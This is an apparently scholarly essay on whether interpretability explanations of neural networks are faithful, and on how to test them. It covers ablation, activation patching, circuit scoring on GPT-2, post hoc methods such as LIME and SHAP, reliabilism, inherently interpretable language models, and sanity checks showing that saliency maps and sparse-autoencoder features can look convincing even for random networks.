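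Optimising explanations for plausibility can make their plausibility useless as evidence that they are true. Suppose that an explanation has a 0.3 probability of being true, and that readers find 80 per cent of true explanations and 40 per cent of false ones convincing. Finding an explanation convincing then raises its probability to about 0.46. If engineers train the method until readers find 95 per cent of both the true and the false explanations convincing, the probability stays at 0.3. An explanation that fits every possible result likewise gains no support from any of them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It repeats a criticism by Leavitt and Morcos that heat maps and pictures of a network's components often build intuitions without yielding a claim that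 an experiment could refute.

The pass rate for false explanations is the difficult number to estimate. The shop's analyst would probably have underestimated it, because the explanation based on the word "terrible" was almost certain to do well on reviews in which that word correlated with length. One way to estimate the rate is to run the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing.

A test can also reject true explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests in use for language models rested on three assumptions, and they left open whether these were sound. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. The second is that a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third, which researchers use to test heat maps, is that each part of the input contributes independently of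 the rest. A test based on the first assumption would wrongly reject a method for giving different explanations of a network that counts words and a network that counts letters, if the two always produced the same labels.

Even a sound test may establish something different from what readers believe. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines classifiers in which one component selects some words of a text and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second component provably received nothing else. Readers assume that the prediction depends on what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess the classifier's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On a set of film reviews where chance was 50 per cent,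 it scored about 60 per cent for one such classifier and 63 per cent for another, so the positions carried information about the decision. This does not show that the second component used that information, but the accepted standard of faithfulness did not rule this out.

These arguments don't prove that every explanation needs a test. Under Bayes' rule, a researcher could still believe an untested explanation if its virtues and background knowledge justified a probability of 0.95. The case for requiring tests depends on the further claim that such confidence is seldom justified for neural networks, because researchers can't simply assume that networks work in the simplest way or the way humans do. Testing is also unusually easy for neural networks because researchers have complete access to them.

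### Ablation, patching and interchange

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part of the network by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from some other input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give formulas for two questions that ablation can answer. Let *M* be a score for the behaviour of interest, averaged over a set of inputs. For a group of parts *S*,

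necessity = 1 − (*M* with *S* ablated ÷ *M* intact)

sufficiency = *M* with everything except *S* ablated ÷ *M* intact

Suppose a language model is completing "the capital of France is", and *M* is its score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". *M* is 4 when the model is intact, 1 when *S* is ablated, and 3.2 when only *S* is left working. The necessity of *S* is then 0.75 and its sufficiency is 0.8.

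A false explanation can easily get a high necessity score. If an analyst claims that *S* stores facts about France when it actually holds general information about grammar, ablating it may still ruin the answer. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend ablating random parts of the same size for comparison, and checking whether the original ablation also damages unrelated behaviours. The opposite error occurs when two parts of the network can each do the job. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so both appear unnecessary.

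Activation patching, as in the earlier example of France and Italy, asks for more than damage. The researcher copies the activation of *S* from a run on one prompt, the source, into a run on another, the base, and measures how far the output moves:

recovery = (*M* patched − *M* base) ÷ (*M* source − *M* base)

*M* might be 4 for the base prompt (France) and −4 for the source prompt (Italy). If patching *S* brings the score to −2, recovery is −6 ÷ −8, or 0.75. Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and becomes unstable when the two prompts give similar scores. A variant, path patching, changes only what one part sends to one other part, so it can test a claim about the route information takes.

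An interchange intervention tests whether an activation plays the role of a particular variable in an explanation. Suppose a network adds three single-digit numbers, and an analyst thinks it adds the first two and stores their sum in a certain activation. The analyst runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies the activation from the second run into the first. If the explanation is right, this replaces the stored 3 with 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. An answer of 6 would suggest that the activation was irrelevant, and an answer of 15 would suggest that it already held the final total. Neither original sum equals 12, so a false explanation is unlikely to predict that answer by luck, and even less likely to predict the answers for a hundred such pairs.

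Causal scrubbing uses replacements that should make no difference. According to the same explanation, the activation for 1 + 2 + 3 is interchangeable with the activation for 2 + 1 + 9, because the first two numbers add up to 3 in both. If swapping them changes the answer, the activation must carry something that the explanation omits.

### Scoring a circuit

Researchers judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality, according to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). Faithfulness has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. A circuit is faithful if it performs almost as well as the whole model when everything outside the circuit is disabled. The score therefore compares only outputs, and checking the intermediate steps requires other tests.

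Wang and colleagues defined the three criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Their proposed circuit consists of attention heads, which move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called Name Movers copies the other name.

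*F*(*C*) is the average amount by which the right name outscores the wrong one when only the circuit *C* is working, and *F*(*M*) is the same quantity for the whole model. The backslash means "without".

- Faithfulness requires |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| to be small.
- Completeness requires |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| to be small for every set *K* of parts of the circuit, so that the circuit and the model still agree after losing the same parts.
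- Minimality requires that, for every part *v*, there is some set *K* for which |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large, so that *v* matters at least when some other parts are missing.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the need for all three with a model that contains two identical circuits, *A* and *B*, either of which can do the whole task. Suppose the model scores 4 if at least one circuit works and 0 otherwise. The table compares three explanations of this model. The minimality column gives the score of the least important part, with *K* chosen to make that part matter as much as possible.

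| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* alone | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| *A* and *B* | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| *A*, *B* and an idle part | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three are perfectly faithful. The first fails on completeness because removing *A* leaves the proposed circuit empty, while the model still works using *B*. The third fails on minimality because removing the idle part never has any effect.

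GPT-2 has spares of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Movers at once, the score fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They added these backup heads to the circuit, whose score then differed from the whole model's 3.56 by 0.46, or 13 per cent. They describe the circuit as achieving 87 per cent of the model's performance.

Completeness was harder to establish. A circuit of only 20 parts has about a million possible sets *K*, too many to try. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search that built up *K* one head at a time, looking for the largest gap, reached 3.09, which is most of the original score. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had a faithfulness gap of just 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone. But it was the worse explanation, as random sets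 were enough to show that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict a new kind of mistake. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent before. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This test supports only the claim about repetition, and Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found the confusing sentences without the circuit.

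Scores also vary with the choice of inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) repeats the GPT-2 task with several kinds of sentence. One circuit, found using sentences with added filler, scored 0.33 for faithfulness on sentences about two people and −0.18 on sentences about three. A faithfulness score is therefore uninformative unless the researcher says which inputs it covers.

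### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested an explanation of how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

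Lindsey and colleagues' analysis suggested the two-step explanation. It identified separate groups of features for Dallas, for Texas and for the idea of a capital, and the connections through which these groups promoted the answer. The researchers then suppressed each group in turn. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the features that prepare the model to name a capital. Suppressing "capital" weakened those features and left "Texas" largely unchanged.

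In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues used a matching prompt about Oakland to identify the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap might have left the answer unchanged or produced nonsense, but there would be no reason to expect the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues had also fixed the labels and groupings of the features before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust the explanation to suit the results.

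The experiment shows that the model can use a representation of a state to produce the name of its capital, and that changing which state is represented changes the answer to this prompt. It is less clear how much the original answer depended on this route, because a strong enough intervention on one route can outweigh another. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut.

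Another limit is that the features belong to a substitute for the model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate part of Claude's computation. For each prompt, they corrected its errors with terms that nobody can interpret, and they took the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, directly from Claude. They traced the path from Dallas to Austin in this substitute, but they intervened on Claude itself, so the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. That answer supports the claim that Claude represents the state and uses it, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that Claude's computation divides into the same features, joined by the same connections.

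Some of the apparent confirmations were also certain in advance, because the intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which forces certain effects on earlier features to match the predictions. Those matches would occur whether or not the explanation was true, so they are not evidence for it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer. They also say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Although the Dallas result is good evidence about one prompt, little can be inferred from it about how often the method works.

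### Whether the demand is too strict

One could object that perhaps no useful explanation is faithful, since the best-known circuit leaves a gap of 13 per cent and the Dallas explanation covers only part of what the model does. Anyone who insists on faithfulness would then have to reject every useful explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg agree that perfect faithfulness is almost certainly impossible. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and leaves something out, so the two will differ on some inputs. A critic who looks hard enough can always find such an input, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep publishing such counterexamples. The argument applies only to explanations simpler than the model, not to a complete record of its arithmetic.

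Their answer is to grade faithfulness instead of treating it as all or nothing. An explanation method may be faithful enough for one model, task or range of inputs and not for another, so people can rely on it within limits. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Every such circuit would fail an all-or-nothing standard, but researchers who grade faithfulness can report how much each one explains and look for the rest.

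One can therefore require a test and still accept imperfect explanations. The test has to support the particular claim someone makes, and a modest claim needs less support. Wang and colleagues' score reasonably supports the claim that a certain group of heads can produce most of GPT-2's behavior on the kind of sentences they studied, but it is weak support for the broader claim that they have found everything GPT-2 does with names.

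A graded standard can also mislead, because an average can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose an explanation of the hospital's classifier correctly predicts what happens to 980 of 1,000 messages, and the other 20 are the only ones about a dangerous reaction to a drug. The explanation scores 98 per cent but fails in every case where a patient's life might depend on it. An explanation can also fail when the inputs change. Lee and colleagues describe a feature that researchers had found in chat conversations and associated with a model's refusals of improper requests, but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. A hospital would need to test its explanation on the messages it is most afraid of missing, and test it again if patients began writing differently.

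## The case for trust based on purpose, track record or design

Philosophers and engineers have argued for trusting an explanation of a neural network without checking it against the model, based on what the explanation is for, how well the method behind it has done before, or how the network was built. A nurse could trust an unchecked thermometer reading for similar reasons. An error of a tenth of a degree makes no difference to the treatment, thermometers of that make have given good readings for years, and the manufacturer designed them around a sensor it understands. If one of these arguments works for neural networks, researchers have an alternative to relying on an explanation's virtues or testing every explanation against the model.

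### Inaccuracies that serve a purpose

A post hoc method explains an already trained network, often by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends such methods, using LIME as its main example. LIME makes many altered copies of a single input and records the network's output for each. It then fits a linear model to these results, counting the copies closest to the original most. The linear model gives each feature of the input a weight and adds the weights up, and the features with the largest weights form the explanation.

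Suppose someone applies this method to a 104-word review, which the shop's network labels negative because it has more than 100 words. The method makes copies of the review with words deleted at random. The network labels a copy negative if it has lost up to three words and positive if it has lost more. Which words are deleted makes no difference, so the linear model gives every word about the same small weight. These weights misdescribe the network, which has a sharp cut-off and doesn't respond gradually to each word. But they correctly show that "terrible" matters no more than "the", which would have exposed the analyst's mistake.

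Critics argue that such explanations are rationalisations. As Fleisher presents the objection, the simple model computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives different outputs, so it probably provides no significant understanding of the network. Fleisher accepts both differences, since a simple model that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. But Fleisher rejects the conclusion, because scientists learn a great deal from models that misrepresent their subjects.

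The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature, and assumes that the molecules don't affect one another. They do, and the van der Waals equation, which allows for this, is more accurate, but the ideal gas law works well within known limits. Biologists depart further from reality when they explain why vampire bats feed companions that have failed to find food. One of their models assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. This ignores some of the ways chance affects real populations, but makes it easier to see how sharing food is beneficial in the long run.

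Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its linear models are simple enough to follow. It marks some features as unimportant by setting them to zero, or by greying out parts of an image. It also concentrates on small changes to the input, which suits people who want to know what they could do differently. A rejected loan applicant, for example, can use the information that a slightly higher income would have changed the decision.

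This argument allows an explanation to calculate differently from the network, leave out minor influences, and fail on inputs far from the one it explains, but not to name a feature that made no difference. Fleisher says that if a lender tells an applicant that their income was too low, this needs to be what drove the decision.

The comparison with physics is weakest where LIME sets a feature to zero. A physicist who ignores the forces between molecules knows they exist and has measurements showing how little they matter in a given gas. Someone reading a LIME explanation usually has no other account of the network, and can't tell whether a zero reflects a negligible influence or a mistake. Fleisher concedes that a plainly false model can also be simple, and treats benefits such as simplicity as signs of a good idealisation only if the model is otherwise successful by the usual scientific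 standards, including fit with the data and predictive power. Fleisher also acknowledges that LIME and similar methods often disagree about which features matter most, so successful uses may be rare at present.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise responds to the claim that post hoc explanations must be wrong by pointing out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* sets an even weaker standard, requiring only that a theory be useful and fit what people can observe, but checking that fit still requires observations. These arguments answer the objection that an inaccurate explanation can never be good, without establishing which inaccurate explanations are good.

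### Truth within stated limits

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) starts from the problem that led Jacovi and Goldberg to grade faithfulness: an explanation simple enough to understand must contain some falsehood. Oh's solution, "bounded factivity", requires an explanation to be true within openly stated limits. The equal weights in the example above could be acceptable as an account of what happens when someone deletes a few words from that one review, but not as an account of how the network treats reviews in general.

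An explanation can be false even within its stated limits. Oh cites a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer a network's behaviour. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features of the input. A user who restricted a SHAP explanation to a few similar inputs might still do no better than guessing. Oh therefore requires explanations to lead to predictions that someone then tests.

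Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. They trained networks to recognise the disease in images of pancreatic tissue, and used post hoc methods to see which parts of the images mattered. For the best network, nerve tissue and two less-studied types of hormone-producing cell mattered most, rather than the insulin-producing cells that most accounts of the disease emphasise. The researchers turned their observations into measurable quantities, such as the distance in micrometres between fat cells and islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass, they found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

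This measurement supports a claim about pancreases, but it doesn't test whether the explanation was faithful to the network. The islets could be closer to fat cells in patients even if the network did not use the distance. The network could also have relied on something peculiar to its images, in which case a faithful explanation would have suggested a false hypothesis about the disease. A scientist looking for hypotheses may not mind, because the measurement determines which ones to keep. But the hospital that uses the shop's classifier needs to know which messages the network will miss, and measurements of patients won't show this. Oh acknowledges that bounded factivity still lacks measurable criteria for how narrow the limits must be and for how to assess faithfulness when the aim is to understand the world.

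### How a method earns a record

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. The user does not need to know how the algorithm works. The idea comes from Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán is mainly concerned with outputs such as diagnoses and drug suggestions, but explanation methods are also algorithms, and their outputs are explanations.

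Durán defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. A good track record is therefore only evidence of reliability. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence for computer simulations: checks against mathematics and measurement, agreement between different models, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. They consider expert judgement weak on its own and the checks much stronger. Unlike Goldman, they also require reasons to think that the sources themselves are reliable. If a simulation depends on random numbers, for example, its users need to know that the generator really produces them. Durán and Formanek don't say where this chain of reasons ends.

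A track record supports only the kind of claim that was tested. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people, and Durán reports that it was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that the original photographs did contain a pattern. Durán nevertheless denies that the network's output can justify believing that someone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, not on the shape of a face. The network's accuracy measured only how well it reproduced the labels. Similarly, a method whose explanations have correctly predicted the outputs of 1,000 networks has an excellent record of behavioural faithfulness, but that record does not show that the method can find the steps those networks carry out.

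To acquire a record of finding the steps, a method needs cases in which researchers know the steps by other means. Suppose it has explained 20 networks that researchers built by hand, and was right about 18. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the probability that its next explanation of a similar network will be right is

(18 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) ≈ 0.86

If researchers had instead used the method on 10,000 networks and checked none of the explanations, the formula would give (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 2), or 0.5, the value they started with. A track record can let researchers trust many explanations without testing each one, but only because they have tested others.

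The tested cases must also resemble the new one. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best diagnoses. Similarly, a method that works on small hand-built networks could fail on a large trained one. A track record must also include failures, so a collection of published successes, such as Lindsey and colleagues' examples, does not qualify.

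Even a complete track record may not be enough for someone who has to act on an explanation. Paul Humphreys has argued that a few egregious errors, however rare, should end our confidence in an algorithm. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) defends reliabilism against this objection. Distinguishing belief from action eases the disagreement. If one in 1,000 of a method's explanations is badly wrong, it is reasonable to believe any particular one, though a hospital may still need to check it before acting on it.

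### What agreement between methods adds

Researchers seldom know the correct explanation of a trained network, so they have few cases in which to measure a method's accuracy and build its track record. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose judging methods by their consistency instead, with one criterion for a single method and another for a group of methods.

Explanation method robustness requires a method to explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Let *z*ᵢ be an input together with the network's output, *X*(*z*ᵢ) the explanation of it, and *d*′ and *d* measures of the difference between cases and between explanations. Then

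- if *d*′(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) < *ε*, then *d*(*X*(*z*ᵢ), *X*(*z*ⱼ)) < *δ*;
- if *d*′(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) > *ε*′, then *d*(*X*(*z*ᵢ), *X*(*z*ⱼ)) > *δ*′.

The limits *ε*, *δ*, *ε*′ and *δ*′ depend on the context. Without the second condition, a method that gave every case the same explanation would count as perfectly robust. But different cases sometimes have the same explanation. For example, the shop's network labels a long review of a kettle and a long review of a coat negative for the same reason. Schuster and Boge therefore allow a weaker version, which only requires such coincidences to be improbable.

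Explanatory robustness requires different methods with the same goal to agree when they explain the same case, and not to agree when they explain different cases. Schuster and Boge want researchers to establish each method's robustness before comparing several, because individually unreliable methods may agree by accident.

Popular methods often fail these criteria. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which LIME and SHAP rarely agreed. If two methods give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. Schuster and Boge also cite a study in which a constant shift in the input changed several kinds of heat map but not the network's predictions. Failures like these are good reasons for distrust.

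Agreement between explanation methods can strengthen the evidence they provide when the methods are already better than chance and have different weaknesses, but someone has to check that both conditions hold. Suppose two methods each pick the most important of ten words, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine words. They will agree about 38 per cent of the time and be right in about 95 per cent of those cases. If each method is right only 10 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, they will still agree 10 per cent of the time but be right in only a tenth of those cases. If two methods that are right 60 per cent of the time always make the same mistakes, they will always agree but still be right only 60 per cent of the time. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness, and say that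 benchmark studies, using cases with a known correct explanation, still have to establish how closely the two are related.

### Explanations built into the model

The argument from design would make a separate test unnecessary, because the explanation could not be wrong about the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) urged people to design interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. In a 2020 talk of the same name, Rudin said that interpretable models provide their own explanations, which are "faithful to what the model actually computes". Suppose the shop replaced its network with a rule that gives a review two points for the word "refund" and one for each exclamation mark, and labels it negative if it scores three or more. Anyone could explain a label by adding up the points. The shop's computer chooses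 the label the same way, so there is no second model that could differ from the first.

Rudin also argued that interpretable models do not seem to lose accuracy in high-stakes decisions, because people who understand a model can find and correct its faults. Fleisher agrees that simple models do as well as neural networks for many uses, but notes that many developers think networks do much better at tasks such as image recognition and translation. A rule simple enough to check by hand cannot replace a language model. The harder problem is to build an explanation into a network that remains too large for a person to read.

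Attention weights once seemed to make language models inherently interpretable. Many of these models combine the activations at different words into a weighted average, and researchers displayed the weights to indicate which words a model had relied on. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that they could often substitute very different weights and get nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model learns its attention weights together with the rest of its computation, so weights substituted afterwards may not belong to any model that training would produce. They added that the existence of another explanation does not show that the original is false. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has verified it.

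Both sides of this dispute accepted that the attention weights were part of the computation, but it was doubtful whether a large weight on a word showed that the model relied on that word. By the time a model forms the average, the activation at one word usually carries information about its neighbours. In "the service was terrible", a large weight on "was" may be how the model uses information about "terrible". Interpreting the weight as reliance on "was" would then be a mistake, even though the number comes directly from the model.

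Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, state more exactly what a designer has to guarantee. They work with attributions, which assign shares of an output to words or concepts, and call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that it correctly predicts, to within a tolerance *ξ*, how much an intervention will change the model's score for a word:

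|observed change − predicted change| ≤ *ξ*

Validity means that training has prepared the model for the intervention. Methods that delete words often replace them with random words or strings of zeros, which may never have appeared in training. The model's output may reflect its reaction to unfamiliar inputs rather than the importance of the deleted word.

Their language model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. It learned to fill in words that a special mask had hidden, so masking a word is a familiar event for it. Just before the output, a concept module splits the score for each possible next word *y* into contributions:

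score(*y*) = sum of the contributions of the concepts + remainder

Suppose the score for "Paris" is 5.0, of which 3.1 comes from a concept labelled "France", 1.2 from "capital cities" and 0.7 from the remainder. The attribution predicts that removing "France" will reduce the score to 1.9. This prediction must be right because the score is the sum of these numbers, so no experiment is needed to check it.

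The guarantee is exact, but it covers only the last step of the computation. The sum does not explain how the billions of earlier operations produced 3.1 for "France", and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable. Attributions to words have limits too. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either is enough for a negative label, masking one word at a time gives both a score of zero. Ablation has the same problem when two parts of a network can each do the same job.

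Madsen and colleagues require three conditions beyond agreement and validity for a model to count as inherently interpretable. The table shows how Steerling-8B's design addresses all five conditions for concepts.

| Condition | Requirement | How the design addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output | The concept module lies on the path to the output |
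| Agreement | Attributions predict the effects of interventions | The score is an exact sum |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the interventions | Changes to a concept stay within values the model has seen |
| Interpretation | The label describes what the concept's numbers encode | Training uses text annotated with concepts |
| Coverage | The concepts account for a large enough share of the output | The remainder is reported separately |

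Architecture cannot guarantee that the labels are right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" whose numbers also carry hidden information about gender. The attribution would correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but a reader would still misunderstand what the model was using. Jacovi and Goldberg's classifiers had a similar fault, because the positions of the selected words carried information that readers did not expect. Such errors can be found only by comparing the label with what the numbers respond to. Inherently interpretable models still need this check, even though there is no need to test whether they use the variable.

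Designing models to be interpretable also now sacrifices much less performance than many researchers expected. Madsen and colleagues used software to label more than a trillion words and word fragments with over 33,000 concepts, then trained two types of model with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of computing. Models with the module performed slightly worse for the same amount of computing, but the gap did not grow with scale. The larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and depended less on the unexplained remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. This extends part of Rudin's case to language models, but it mostly benefits people who can train a new one. Madsen and colleagues say the approach can also be used to further train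 an existing model, with weaker guarantees.

### From the model to the world

Design can guarantee only facts about the network, but scientists often want to learn about the world from an explanation, as in the diabetes study. Oh and Jin argue from three cases that no degree of reliability or faithfulness is enough for this.

In the first, researchers trained networks to detect a viral infection in chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that radiographers use to distinguish left from right. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The explanation was faithful and had passed a test. But the markers predicted the infection only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half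 their performance at new hospitals. The researchers needed to know about X-rays and the images' sources to recognise that the markers had nothing to do with the disease.

Testing at more hospitals does not always expose such an error. Suppose that sick patients everywhere lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A network that detects the position will then make the same predictions for every available patient as one that detects the disease. To distinguish the two networks, researchers would have to alter an image so that it shows the disease without the usual position, or find a ward that positions everyone identically. Both methods require knowledge of the disease that researchers cannot get from either network.

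Finally, Oh and Jin imagine a network that is right about every possible input and relies on nothing spurious. Two such networks could still produce their answers by different internal steps, with only one network's steps matching how the world produces the outcome. A scientist with a faithful explanation of either network would have the same evidence that the network is reliable and the explanation is faithful. If that evidence led the scientist to believe that the world works as the network does, the belief would be true for only one of the networks.

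One could try to avoid this by building known causes into the network's design. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a network may be true of the world, but point out that it is then true because of what the designers already knew. The design also determines only which parts of the computation feed into which, so each part may still work quite differently from the phenomenon.

Oh and Jin do not oppose using explanations to suggest how a phenomenon might work, as long as other evidence makes the suggestion worth taking seriously. They agree that Durán's reliabilism can justify believing a network's predictions, but argue that it cannot justify a claim about mechanism. The diabetes researchers measured the tissue and found that islets lie closer to fat cells in patients. Further experiments on the pancreas are needed to determine whether the fat cells harm the islets.

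## Do convincing explanations turn out to be false of the model?

If convincing explanations were nearly always faithful, researchers could rely on them and skip most tests. Researchers can check this by explaining a network whose weights are random rather than set by training. Such a network has learned nothing, so if a method still produces its usual kind of explanation, that explanation must come from something other than training. In other experiments, explanations of trained networks looked right at first but stopped looking right when researchers tried new data or a different intervention.

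### Heat maps of random networks

A heat map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps for trained image classifiers with maps for the same classifiers after randomising their weights layer by layer, starting from the output. Simple gradient maps, which show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, differed substantially after randomisation, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while working back through the network, gave almost the same maps however many layers were random.

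In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the wrong labels with more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. Someone looking at the map could easily conclude that the network had learned the digit's shape.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and needs neither a network nor training data. Outlines usually belong to the object in the picture, so such a map looks sensible whatever the network has learned. Sometimes the researchers could measure a change in the map that was hard to see. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers. But when they took account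 of whether each pixel counted for or against the label, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the randomization began.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that these results depend on the choice of images. It uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the object that mattered and gave a visibly different map for a random network. The results probably differ because almost any map will highlight the object in a picture that contains only one. The original experiment therefore shows that a map can look right while revealing almost nothing about what the network learned, but it doesn't justify rejecting guided backpropagation for every task.

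This evidence is about plausibility to readers. A heat map contains hardly any claim whose simplicity or unity a person could assess, so its failures are weak evidence about conceptual plausibility.

### Features of random language models

Sparse autoencoders rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features. They produce more definite explanations because researchers describe what each feature responds to. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A separate language model described each feature based on the passages that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages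 were words that activated the feature.

For the largest model in the study, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only for a control in which each word received new random numbers every time it appeared. For the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively badly, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones well. The problem may therefore be worse in larger models, which people most want to explain.

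The descriptions of the random networks could still be true. One feature of an untrained model was described as responding to the word "papers", and it did. This can happen because random weights still turn the same word into similar numbers each time. Suppose that an activation *x* is a combination of a few ingredients *z*, so that *x* = *Dz*. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which is a combination of the same few ingredients. An autoencoder can then find them again. But it would be wrong to infer that training had built a detector for "papers".

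Heap and colleagues found a difference that did not show up in the average scores. In later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words. One responded to phrases about economic development. Features of the random models mostly continued to respond to only one word or a few. So they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

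These results apply to both kinds of plausibility. The explanation "This feature responds to the word 'papers'" is easy to believe, and it is also short, precise and in line with what researchers expect to find. None of those qualities indicates whether training produced the feature.

An experiment with known answers gives more direct evidence about conceptual plausibility. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four types accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered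 43 per cent. The researchers had given each autoencoder the correct total number of features and the correct number to use at once, so the resulting explanations were about as simple as the truth. They also reproduced the activations fairly accurately, but most of their features were wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

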